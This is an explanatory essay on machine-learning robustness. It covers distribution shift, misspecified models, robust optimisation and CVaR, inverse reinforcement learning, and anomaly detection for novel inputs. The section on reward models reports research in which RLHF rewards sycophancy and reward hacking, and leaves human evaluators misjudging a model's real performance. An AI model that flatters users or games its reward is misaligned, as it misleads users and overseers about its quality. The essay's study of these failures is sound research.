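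In the tank example, suppose the only available rules are to follow one of the cues or do the opposite. The cues disagree on 23 per cent of photographs in training and 50 per cent in use, so half the divergence is 27 points. The best single rule is to follow the outline, which gives λ = 20 + 20 = 40 points. Leaving out the sampling term, the bound for the classifier that follows the sky is 5 + 27 + 40 = 72 per cent. Its true error is 50 per cent, so the bound is correct, but it is no help because even tossing a coin would give an error below 72 per cent. Someone who optimistically assumed that λ was 10 points would get a bound of 42 per cent, which is below the true error. The theorem is most useful for showing that no amount of unlabelled data from the new setting can replace some knowledge of the right answers there.

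### The 92 and 58 per cent figures

The two accuracy figures Steinhardt used to illustrate fragility appear in Daumé and Marcu's paper, first published in a journal in 2006. But they are for two classifiers on the same test set, not one classifier on two test sets.

Daumé and Marcu compared several ways of training a classifier to sort mentions in a text into six types: persons, organisations, locations, geopolitical entities, weapons and vehicles. They tested the classifiers on personal conversations.

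| Training examples | Accuracy on conversations |
|---|---|
| About 23,000 from news | 57.6% |
| About 1,000 from conversations | 81.2% |
| Both sets, simply pooled | 84.9% |
| Both sets, with the new adaptation method | 92.1% |
| None; always answer "person" | 77.8% |

The 92 per cent is therefore the best method's score with some labelled conversations. The paper does not give the news classifier's score on news, so the size of any fall is unknown.

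The corrected result still supports Steinhardt's point and is in one respect worse than his version. After training on 23,000 examples from news, the classifier did 20 points worse on conversations than a program that always answers "person". Words like "I" and "my wife" are far more common in conversations than in newspapers, so both the words and the class frequencies differed from the training data.

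The adaptation method treats each collection as a mix of material specific to it and material common to both, so that the classifier can use the news examples where they apply. The method needs the labelled conversations to do this.

The shift did less damage on Daumé and Marcu's three other tests. Classifiers trained only on data from the other setting scored 78.3, 95.5 and 94.6 per cent, against 83.5, 97.4 and 94.7 per cent for those trained only on data from the setting they were tested in. Steinhardt had picked the most severe of the four cases. Performance can become arbitrarily poor, as he said, but a visible change of source can also have almost no effect on it.

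### Liang's project

Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, wanted systems that could cope with distribution shift or at least notice it. His 2015 project had a recommended grant of $255,160 from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind that January's open letter. The grant summary, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, describes three obstacles to safe use. Learning methods fit the outputs in the training data without capturing the reasons behind them. They are also designed for one set of conditions, so a self-driving car that drives well in most conditions might do arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. Finally, most systems cannot detect that their assumptions have failed, so they keep acting on inputs far outside their scope.

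Liang proposed handling changed conditions with minimax optimisation, which trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case within a "safe" family of distributions. Suppose the family includes every share of night images from 0 to 40 per cent, and engineers can replace the earlier vision system with one that errs on 5 per cent of day images and 12 per cent of night images. At 10 per cent night, the replacement is slightly worse, with an error of 5.7 per cent against 4.8. At 40 per cent, the worst case for both systems, it is much better, with 7.8 per cent against 13.2, so minimax training would select it. The guarantee covers only the distributions in the family, which somebody has to choose in advance.

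He proposed capturing the reasons behind the outputs with models whose hidden variables represent the process that produced the data. The grant summary gives the example of a car that passes its validation tests without understanding the human values behind the desired behaviour. This is close to the AI risk community's worry, but the technical part of the proposal deals with recovering hidden structure from data and doesn't address the goals a system would use it for.

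The project also led to a method that lets a system answer "don't know". In slides from the Future of Life Institute (2017), Liang considered all the models of a given form that fit the training data, and had the system answer only if they agreed. Checking every model was slow, so his team picked two sufficiently random ones and compared their answers. They tested this on questions about US geography, with 800 examples for training and 280 for testing. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, the method guarantees that every answer it gives is correct, provided the modelling assumptions hold.

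Liang explained the appeal of abstaining in a later interview, Marquart's *Transparent and Interpretable AI* (2018), calling average accuracy "not a good interface for AI safety". Knowing that a system is right 80 per cent of the time does not help much when someone asks it how many painkillers to take.

### Estimating error without labels

Another result of the project was a method for estimating a model's error in a new setting from unlabelled inputs, which Steinhardt and Liang described in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. The paper came out in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt co-wrote. Steinhardt and Liang wanted to avoid the assumptions behind earlier methods. They noted that importance weighting can handle only small changes, and that methods for larger changes often assumed the model had the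 correct mathematical form, which is often untrue in practice.

Their main assumption is that an input divides into three parts, or "views", that are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Among photographs that contain a tank, for example, an unusual reading from one view must not make an unusual reading from another more likely. The model's loss must also be the sum of one contribution from each view, plus a term that engineers can calculate without labels.

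A simplified case shows why three views are enough. Suppose there are two equally common classes and three cues, A, B and C, each as accurate on one class as on the other. Let a be the share of cases where A is right minus the share where it is wrong, and define b and c similarly. If the cues' errors are independent, the rate at which A and B agree minus the rate at which they disagree is a × b.

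Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of unlabelled cases, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. Then:

ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32, bc = 0.24

a² = (ab × ac) / bc = 0.64, so a = 0.8

Cue A is therefore right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C, without any labels. Two cues give only one equation for two unknowns, so comparing the sky and the outline could not show which had failed.

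The equations have another solution, a = −0.8, in which all three cues are usually wrong. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of a model that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart. If people swapped the two names after training, the unlabelled images would look the same as before. The method assumes the most favourable matching between the model's classes and the real ones, so its estimate is reliable only if the model still leans towards the correct labels.

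The full method handles many classes, and losses that depend on how confident the model is. It averages the products of the model's scores across pairs and triples of views, then solves the resulting equations for the typical score of each class when each class is the true one. Combined with the class frequencies, these scores give the expected loss. The method needs more unlabelled inputs for more classes or greater precision, but not for more pixels or parameters. The usual guarantee that the error will be close to the training error depends on the two settings being similar. This method instead guarantees that the error will be close to the estimate if the views are independent, so the new setting can be very different from the old one.

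The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. They built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each to guarantee that the three views were independent. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then dimmed each pixel in 10,000 test images according to its distance from the centre. The method estimated the model's error accurately across a range of distortions.

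They also used the estimate to retrain the model without labels from the new setting. The retrained model did worse than the original when there was little distortion, but much better when there was more, and its performance then stayed close to that of a model trained on labelled images of the new kind. When starting from only 300 labelled examples, it generally did well, but its results varied more.

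These results show that the calculation works when its assumption is true, as it was for these constructed images, but not how often natural data meet that assumption. Fog in an ordinary photograph, for example, could lead all three views to the same wrong answer. Steinhardt and Liang could relax the assumption somewhat, for instance to allow several ways of writing the digit 4, but they called it the most restrictive part of their framework and left open what happens when the views are partly dependent. Others kept working on the problem, including Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), who aimed both to estimate accuracy on unlabelled inputs and to identify the individual mistakes.

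### What later measurements found

Even a small, unintended shift can lower a model's accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They used the original sources, followed the original instructions and labelled the photographs by a similar process. Models were still less accurate on the new photographs than on the old, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

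Chance could not explain this, because with 10,000 new ImageNet photographs it would move a score by only about one point either way. Another suspect was overuse of the old test sets, since researchers had been choosing models by their scores on them for years. If that were the cause, later models should have gained little on the new photographs. But on ImageNet the relation between the two scores was close to a straight line:

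new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The best model on the old ImageNet test scored 82.9 per cent there and 72.2 per cent on the new test. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed, so the old test was still a good guide to which model was better. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. A benchmark score therefore depends on small decisions about which photographs to keep, even when nobody intends a shift.

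Koh, Sagawa, Liang and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, to study larger shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used several of its datasets to check whether the pattern from ImageNet held more widely. Accuracy before a shift correlated strongly with accuracy after it on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs. The correlation held across different kinds of models, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

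This partly answers Steinhardt's complaint that nobody could predict when a model would work elsewhere. Where the correlation holds, engineers can expect the model that does better on ordinary test data to remain better under shift, and general gains in accuracy also improve performance there, though accuracy still drops. The correlation was weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue images and some artificial distortions. In the tank example it would be reversed, since the rule with the lower error in training has the higher error in use. Engineers can't tell from ordinary test scores which of these situations a model is in.

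### Large language models

Large language models learn from huge, varied collections of text before developers adapt them to particular uses, so fewer inputs are wholly unfamiliar to them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits this broad training with generally improving robustness over earlier architectures. It also lists shifts that remain difficult, including very long inputs and, as a 2025 study found, conversations with many turns. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, struggle in the same settings.

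It is also harder to say what counts as a shift for these models, and many studies assume one without measuring it. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how real requests differ between periods, groups of users and regions, using WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The mix of requests changed moderately over time and much more between regions. The average similarity was 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions, on a scale where 1 means that two collections match and 0 means that they barely overlap.

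They then adapted three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to requests from one setting and tested them in another. In each test, another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the adapted model or the same base model trained on requests from the new setting gave the better answer. The model from the other setting lost 73 per cent of these comparisons on average, and 88 per cent when the settings were different user groups.

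These figures come from comparisons of models' answers and don't measure falls in accuracy. A model can lose a comparison because its answer is slightly less helpful, and two equally good models would each lose up to half. The experiment shows that examples from the right users help a lot when developers adapt a small model. The three models were much smaller than the OpenAI models that answered the original requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well the largest systems handle distribution shift. Larger falls do occur on particular tasks. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 study in which natural changes to the wording of passages reduced reading comprehension by up to 70 per cent.

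The text may not show all of the shift. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide a shift into observable and unobservable parts, and argue that established corrections deal only with the observable part. For example, two groups of patients may describe their symptoms in the same words but differ in an illness that nobody mentions. Reweighting the words would not correct for this difference. Lin and colleagues instead calculate a limit on how badly a model could perform for a given strength of the hidden variables. In their experiments, training with these limits improved performance in the new setting more than standard corrections did. They could also infer the hidden variables' strength, but only with labels from that setting.

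## Model misspecification and planning for known errors

A system can also fail in surroundings that have not changed at all, because its model was wrong from the start. Suppose a self-driving car has to predict how far it will travel once it brakes. On a certain road the true distance in metres is the square of the speed in km/h, divided by 200, so the car needs 12.5 metres at 50 km/h and 50 metres at 100 km/h. Its designers can go wrong in three ways:

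- They use the right formula with a wrong number in it, such as 250 instead of 200.
- They use a kind of formula that cannot match the true distances whatever numbers they put in, such as a straight line.
- They get the distances exactly right but give the car a wrong objective, such as saving time at any cost to pedestrians.

Researchers use the word "misspecification" for all three. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses it more narrowly, for a model that can't match the true distribution under any choice of its parameters. Only the straight line is misspecified by that definition. Enough braking tests will bring the 250 close to 200, but they won't make the straight line correct, and they don't show how much a pedestrian's safety matters.

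### Why more data does not help

Suppose the engineers fit the straight line that gives the smallest average squared error, using tests spread evenly over a range of speeds (v).

| Speeds tested | Best straight line | Prediction at 30 km/h (truth: 4.5 m) | Prediction at 100 km/h (truth: 50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 km/h | 0.25v − 2.1 | 5.4 m | 22.9 m |
| 50 to 100 km/h | 0.75v − 27.1 | −4.6 m | 47.9 m |

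The first line is accurate to within about 2 metres at the speeds tested, so it would do fairly well on held-out tests from the same range. At 100 km/h, it predicts less than half the distance the car needs to stop. A million more tests at low speed would only estimate the same line more precisely. Tests at high speed produce a different line, which predicts a negative braking distance at the low speeds driven on a quiet street.

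Steinhardt also used the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. He distinguished misspecification from overfitting, in which a model is too complex for the amount of data and learns the noise. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification, because a misspecified model's best parameters vary from one situation to another.

One reader of the essay objected that a capable system would abandon the straight line and try other curves until one fitted. That would work for the car, because the line's errors follow a visible pattern, with predictions that are too long at medium speeds and too short at low and high speeds. It is less promising when the data never include what the engineers want to learn, as with human preferences.

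### Planning against an adversary with a budget

The first four methods that Dietterich reviewed in his presidential address deal with known unknowns, and he connected all four to the idea of optimising against an adversary. In its basic form this is called robust optimisation. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that it describes uncertainty as a set of possible values, without assigning them probabilities. The planner then solves:

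choose the action x that maximises [ the minimum, over every u in the set U, of J(x, u) ]

Here J(x, u) is how well action x turns out if the uncertain quantities have the values u. The planner chooses x as if an adversary will then pick the worst u in the set.

A delivery van has a choice of two routes, again with invented numbers. The motorway takes 50 minutes, but accidents could add as much as 150. The back streets take 60 minutes, and delays could add as much as 25. If the adversary may cause every possible delay at once, the motorway takes 200 minutes and the back streets 85, so the van always uses the back streets. If the adversary may also close any road, no route is certain to get through, and the van has no reason to leave the depot. Dietterich noted that such plans are often very poor, because the adversary can create a disastrous case that has little to do with what usually goes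 wrong.

The remedy is to give the adversary a budget, which limits the total delay it can add. With a budget of 20 minutes, the motorway is better because it takes at most 70 minutes and the back streets 80. With 60 minutes, the back streets are better because they take at most 85 minutes and the motorway 110. The choice changes at 35 minutes. Engineers can solve the problem for a range of budgets to see how much performance they give up for each degree of protection. For example, a van that takes the back streets loses ten minutes on a day without delays. This trade-off is called the "price of robustness". *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) credits the budget to Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, and also found that even their budget can be overprotective in some problems.

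Nothing in the mathematics tells the engineers whether 20 or 60 minutes is the right budget. They have to know something about traffic.

### Regularization as protection against moved examples

Most machine learning engineers already use a form of robust optimisation without calling it that. To prevent overfitting they add a penalty for complexity to the training loss, a practice known as regularization:

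total loss + λ × ‖w‖

For a linear classifier, w is the vector of weights it gives to the features of an input, ‖w‖ is the length of that vector, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. When ‖w‖ is large, a small change in the input can change the classifier's score a lot.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is exactly equivalent to a defence against an adversary for one standard classifier, the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Its loss is zero for examples safely on the correct side and grows steadily the further an example lies towards the wrong side. The adversary can move the training examples by a total distance of at most λ.

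Moving an example by a distance d changes its score by at most d × ‖w‖, so the total loss rises by at most λ × ‖w‖ however the adversary divides the budget. If some example is already on the wrong side, the adversary can reach that maximum by using the whole budget to push it further. The worst possible loss is then the ordinary loss plus λ × ‖w‖, which is the formula with the penalty. With ‖w‖ = 3 and λ = 0.2, for example, the adversary can add up to 0.6. The proof requires at least one misclassified example, so it applies to data that no straight boundary separates perfectly.

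Earlier work had let the adversary move every example to its worst position at the same time. Xu and colleagues considered this too conservative, because the worst cases are unlikely to all happen together.

The result gives λ a meaning, but engineers usually choose the λ that works best on held-out data from the training distribution. The adversary can also make only small changes to the inputs and cannot change the labels. A tank classifier that relies on the weather could be stable under such changes and still be useless on the Pentagon's photographs.

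### Maximising the average of the worst outcomes

The standard objective in planning is the expected total reward, which can hide disasters. Dietterich gave the example of a conservation plan that has a good expected result, but under which the species goes extinct a quarter of the time. An alternative is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In his illustration, with α at 10 per cent, the ordinary plan has a CVaR of 3.06. The plan that maximises CVaR raises this to 3.94 but gives up a significant part of the best outcomes.

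*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that optimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), which expresses an aversion to risk, also protects against a wrong model. If an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to η, as long as the probabilities still add up to one, the worst expected result it can cause equals the CVaR for the worst 1/η of outcomes.

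Suppose plan A yields 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while plan B always yields 6. If the model is right, plan A is better, with an average of 9. But an adversary with η = 10 can multiply the probability of getting nothing by ten, from 0.1 to 1. Plan A is then worth 0, while plan B is still worth 6. The average over the worst 10 per cent of plan A's outcomes is also 0, because those are the cases where it yields nothing.

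| Adversary's limit η | Share of worst outcomes, 1/η | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 25% | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 6 |

The two calculations agree in every row because they are the same calculation. Averaging the worst quarter of outcomes means multiplying their probabilities by four and all other probabilities by zero, which is also the most damaging change an adversary can make if it can multiply each probability by at most four. Someone who thinks the model's probabilities could be wrong by a factor of more than four should choose plan B.

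In a plan with many steps, the adversary can interfere at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any course of events cannot exceed η. With η = 10 and two steps, the adversary could use the whole factor of ten at once or about 3.2 each time. Without this limit, ten steps would allow a total factor of ten billion. Chow and colleagues pointed out that this makes their method much less conservative than earlier ones, in which the worst could happen at every step.

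They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to cross a map of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles. They planned one route to minimise expected cost and another to minimise cost in the worst 11 per cent of outcomes. To imitate errors in the map, they then shifted about half the obstacles by one square and ran each route 400 times. The ordinary route failed more than 120 times and the cautious route 5 times, while the cautious route's cost on successful runs was only about 4 per cent higher. The theorem does not cover these errors, because the adversary multiplies probabilities, and an obstacle on a square that was empty on the map had a probability of zero, which no multiplier can raise. The cautious route still did well because it kept away from obstacles.

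The planning algorithm in the same paper contains a mistake. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can return a plan that is not the best, no matter how fine the calculation. The algorithm in effect lets the planner respond after the adversary has divided up the budget, but a real plan has to come first, so the algorithm can compute a value that no plan achieves. Several other groups had built on the algorithm by then, and Hau and colleagues noted that the mistake affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Godbout and Durand (2025) later traced the cause further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* and found a decision problem in which no single plan is best at every level of risk. The equivalence between CVaR and the adversary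 does not depend on the algorithm, and methods that track the reward collected so far avoid the mistake.

Dietterich also included robust inference, which applies the same caution to drawing conclusions. Some methods assign probabilities to the possible values of a model's parameters, and others reason with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. A medical program that uses robust inference could choose the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not change.

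### What the guarantees take for granted

Like Liang's minimax training, these methods protect only against the errors their designers included. A plan that keeps a van safe against delays of up to 60 minutes has no guarantee against a 90-minute delay or a strike at the depot. Other methods are needed for problems that the model leaves out entirely.

The guarantees also assume that the objective is correct. A robust plan for Russell's vacuum cleaner, which is rewarded for collecting dirt, would let it keep dumping and re-collecting the same dirt even on a slippery floor with a half-blocked brush.

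Designers could also include the objective in the uncertain set. Suppose they don't know whether people value what plan A produces at 10 or only at 2. Its average is then 9 or 1.8, and a cautious planner would choose plan B. This is sensible, but the adversary can only pick valuations that somebody thought to include. When the car overshoots, its sensors register the error in its braking model, but no sensor measures the gap between an objective and what people want, so evidence of that gap has to come from people.

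### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a person's reward function, a numerical statement of what they want, from their actions. Russell had proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values. In its Bayesian form, for actions a₁ to aₙ in situations s₁ to sₙ:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The reward function R is now a known unknown, because each candidate has a probability. But every term P(a | s, R) comes from a model of how a person with reward function R would act in state s, and that model can be misspecified.

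*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 essay by Steinhardt and Evans, describes how a system can infer the wrong preferences when it makes wrong assumptions about what people know or can do. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes people know all the relevant facts would conclude that the person wanted a walk. A system that wrongly assumes people can take some action may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it.

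They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person who cared enough about the task would have done it on the first day. One model assumed that Alice was rational apart from some random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the model attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had begun. A second model, which allowed for the human tendency to put too much weight on the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. While Alice waited, each extra day of data strengthened the first model's false conclusion, much as more tests at low speed confirm the wrong braking line.

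Good predictions do not rule out such errors. If a person does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a model that assumes the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may score lower, so choosing the model with the best predictions can mean choosing the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans considered the reply that somebody working towards a goal would reveal it in the details of their behaviour. They found this reasonable, but noted that simple statistical models of language had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists expect language to have that structure.

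A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately across many hypothetical situations and still be wrong about what the person values. This limits Steinhardt's hope that engineers could get better models by judging them on such predictions. In one example, Bob smokes and would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well, but a system that offered him cigarettes to help him would be serving his addiction. Even unlimited data about what he would do could not show whether he values smoking or smokes because he is addicted. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices that people make after long reflection, though Steinhardt and Evans said that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm was still a challenge.

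In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) wrote that all the models then used to relate preferences to behaviour were misspecified, because the real relation is much more complex than any of them.

### Misspecified reward models

Developers of language models commonly ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

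P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) calls some of the assumptions behind this formula unrealistic. For example, the formula cannot represent a group in which two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which can happen when people have different priorities. No set of scores fits these preferences, however many comparisons are collected. The best fit scores all three answers equally and predicts an even split for each pair. The paper proposes a method that needs either the model of preferences or the description of the language model that produced the answers to be correct, but not both. This is an improvement, but it gives no protection when both are wrong.

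A reward model can also learn the wrong feature. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) gives the example of sycophancy, where the preferred answers in the training data tend to agree with the user, so the reward model learns to reward agreement. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Optimising the reward amplifies the spurious part, and in one constructed example RLHF makes answers less acceptable to people even though the reward model predicted well in training.

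To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a language model answers half of its questions confidently, and people find 80 per cent of those answers acceptable. It answers the rest hesitantly, and people find 40 per cent acceptable, partly because those answers state their uncertainty. The reward model learns to score confidence highly because the confident answers were acceptable more often. Training then makes every answer confident. The hard questions, which the model used to answer hesitantly, now get confident guesses, and only 20 per cent of these are acceptable. The overall rate falls from 60 to 50 per cent, even though the reward model gives every answer the top score.

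*The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues mathematically that optimising a misspecified reward may cause a sudden, qualitative change in a model's behaviour. It interprets an earlier experiment as an example of this: after RLHF, human evaluators' impression of a model no longer matched its real performance. The experiment fits the theory but does not show how often such sudden changes occur.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the whole problem as one of making decisions with a misspecified model. It points out that training changes which answers the language model gives, so the model may come to give answers that were rare or absent when people made their comparisons. The optimisation causes this distribution shift without any change in the outside world. The braking line was also accurate only at the speeds the engineers had tested, but nothing in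 its training pushed the car to drive at untested speeds.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes part of the problem to reward models that give each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty. It proposes a reward model that also represents its uncertainty, which turns the objective into a known unknown and would let developers penalise answers with uncertain scores. This helps where the comparisons leave room for doubt. But if people consistently preferred flattery, every version of the reward model that fits the data will favour flattery too, and the uncertainty will be low where the objective is wrong. The survey lists objectives that are robust to misspecification among the most important open problems in the field.

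## Unknown unknowns and how a system might detect them

Robust optimisation gives no guarantee against unknown unknowns. Researchers have used that term in two senses, and a method that finds one kind can miss the other.

### Two meanings of the term

Dietterich uses "unknown unknown" to mean an aspect of the world that a system's model does not capture. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar, Horvitz and colleagues (2016) used the term for errors that a system makes with high confidence, and called low-confidence errors known unknowns.

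Their example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may rely on it, much as the tank classifier relied on the sky. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. This error hardly fits Dietterich's definition, because the classifier has a category for dogs and its inputs include nose shape and whiskers. Its model can represent the features that distinguish a white dog from a cat, but training produced the wrong rule.

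The opposite case is a leaf shown to a program trained only on insects. For Dietterich, the leaf is an unknown unknown because the program has no category for it. But if the program labels it an insect with only 30 per cent confidence, Lakkaraju and colleagues would call the error a known unknown. A person who checked every low-confidence answer would catch this error but miss the white dog, which the program mislabels with high confidence.

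### Why no model is complete

Nobody can list every condition an action depends on, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. For example, a car may fail to start because there is a potato in the tail pipe. Nobody can list every consequence of an action either, which is the ramification problem. Starting the car also warms the garage and may wake the neighbours.

Dietterich argued that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. He summarised the theory of machine learning roughly as:

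error rate ∝ model complexity / number of training examples

By this rule, a model 100 times as complex needs about 100 times as many examples to keep the same error rate. A model of everything would need an enormous amount of data, most of it about things that rarely matter to the task.

### The insects and the leaf

Dietterich had encountered the problem in his own work. Each year the US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the insects in freshwater streams to judge the streams' health. Identifying the insects is slow work for experts, so his group at Oregon State trained a computer vision system on 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), the slides for a conference talk, gives the system's accuracy as about 90 per cent.

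Inputs from classes that were absent in training create what researchers call the open category problem. For example, one system was trained to sort images of freshwater insects into 54 groups. The United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets that scientists use in streams bring up leaves, twigs, worms and insects outside the 54 groups. Training had divided the space of possible images into one region for each group, with no region for "none of these". The system therefore had to give a leaf the name of an insect, which would distort the counts that scientists use to assess pollution.

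Dietterich's group hoped that leaves would fall near the boundaries between regions and get low confidence. They sometimes did, but when the group tried rejecting low-confidence images, the equal error rate was more than 20 per cent. This means that at the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected over a fifth of the familiar insects and accepted over a fifth of the novel objects.

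The usual way of calculating confidence helps to explain why this can happen. A typical neural network gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = e^(score of k) / [ sum of e^(score) over all classes ]

Suppose there are only three classes. A clear photograph of a stonefly scores 12 for "stonefly" and 8 for each of the other two classes, and a leaf scores 5, 1 and 1. The probability of "stonefly" is 96 per cent in both cases, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The leaf looks little like a stonefly, but it looks even less like the other two classes.

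In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult, Cruz and colleagues judged existing techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. They also rejected the older remedy of adding a "garbage" class for everything irrelevant.

### Dietterich's grant project

Dietterich's 2015 project on unknown unknowns had a recommended grant of $200,000. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, describes a system that first makes sure its actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then maximises utility. The system would ask people for help when it met something outside its model. It would also track as many variables as possible, including ones the task does not require, to detect anomalies and unexpected side effects.

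Thomas Dietterich's team first studied conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels guaranteed to include the right one at a stated rate. If the set is empty, the system abstains. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that the method worked very well when every test example came from a known class, but that the results were terrible with novel classes. As the amount of training data grew, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, became very confident that the novel examples belonged to known classes. The team saw a similar effect in a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and then given images from the computer game NetHack.

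### Screening for anomalies

The team turned to anomaly detection, which scores how unlike the training data an input is. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train a classifier on the known classes, and train a separate anomaly detector on the same examples.
2. The detector gives each new input x an anomaly score A(x), which is higher the less x resembles the training examples.
3. The system compares A(x) with a threshold τ.
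4. If the score is above τ, the system rejects the input and takes a safe fallback action, such as asking a person.
5. Otherwise, the classifier gives its answer.

The simplest anomaly score is the distance to the nearest training example. Dietterich's team preferred the isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual input tends to end up alone after fewer splits than an input that closely resembles many others.

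In a test on a collection of letters, the detector was trained on A and B and then shown all the others. It did better than conformal prediction, but it had to reject 50 per cent of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the novel ones.

The table applies the two error rates to a hypothetical system that receives 1,000 inputs, 50 of them novel. It is not a comparison of the methods, because recognising insects and recognising letters are different tasks.

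| Error rates | Novel, rejected | Novel, accepted | Familiar, rejected | Familiar, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Insects: 20% of both kinds | 40 | 10 | 190 | 760 |
| Letters: 5% missed, 50% false alarms | 47 or 48 | 2 or 3 | 475 | 475 |

With the error rates from the letter test, screening lowers the share of novel items among accepted inputs from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But the system rejects about 520 inputs, and more than 90 per cent of them are familiar. A laboratory might accept this, since its scientists would have to identify only about half of the specimens by hand, but a self-driving car would be useless if it pulled over for half of all ordinary objects.

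Detection is easier if the system can wait for several inputs. It can compare, say, its latest 100 inputs with the 100 before them and raise an alarm if the two batches differ too much. This can reveal a change that no single input shows clearly, but only after the system has acted on some of the new inputs.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Engineers have no labelled examples of unknown things to help them choose the threshold τ. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, a paper Dietterich co-wrote, found a way around this. They start with two collections, a clean one with only known classes and an unlabelled, mixed one in which a fraction α of the items are "aliens", meaning members of novel classes. For any threshold, let F be the share of items that score below it. Then:

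F(mixed) = (1 − α) × F(clean) + α × F(aliens)

F(aliens) = [ F(mixed) − (1 − α) × F(clean) ] / α

Suppose aliens make up 10 per cent of the mixed items (α = 0.1), and at some threshold 80 per cent of the clean items and 72.5 per cent of the mixed items score below it. The share of aliens below the threshold is then (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.1 = 5 per cent. Without anyone having identified an alien, we can therefore calculate that the detector catches 95 per cent of them and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of familiar items.

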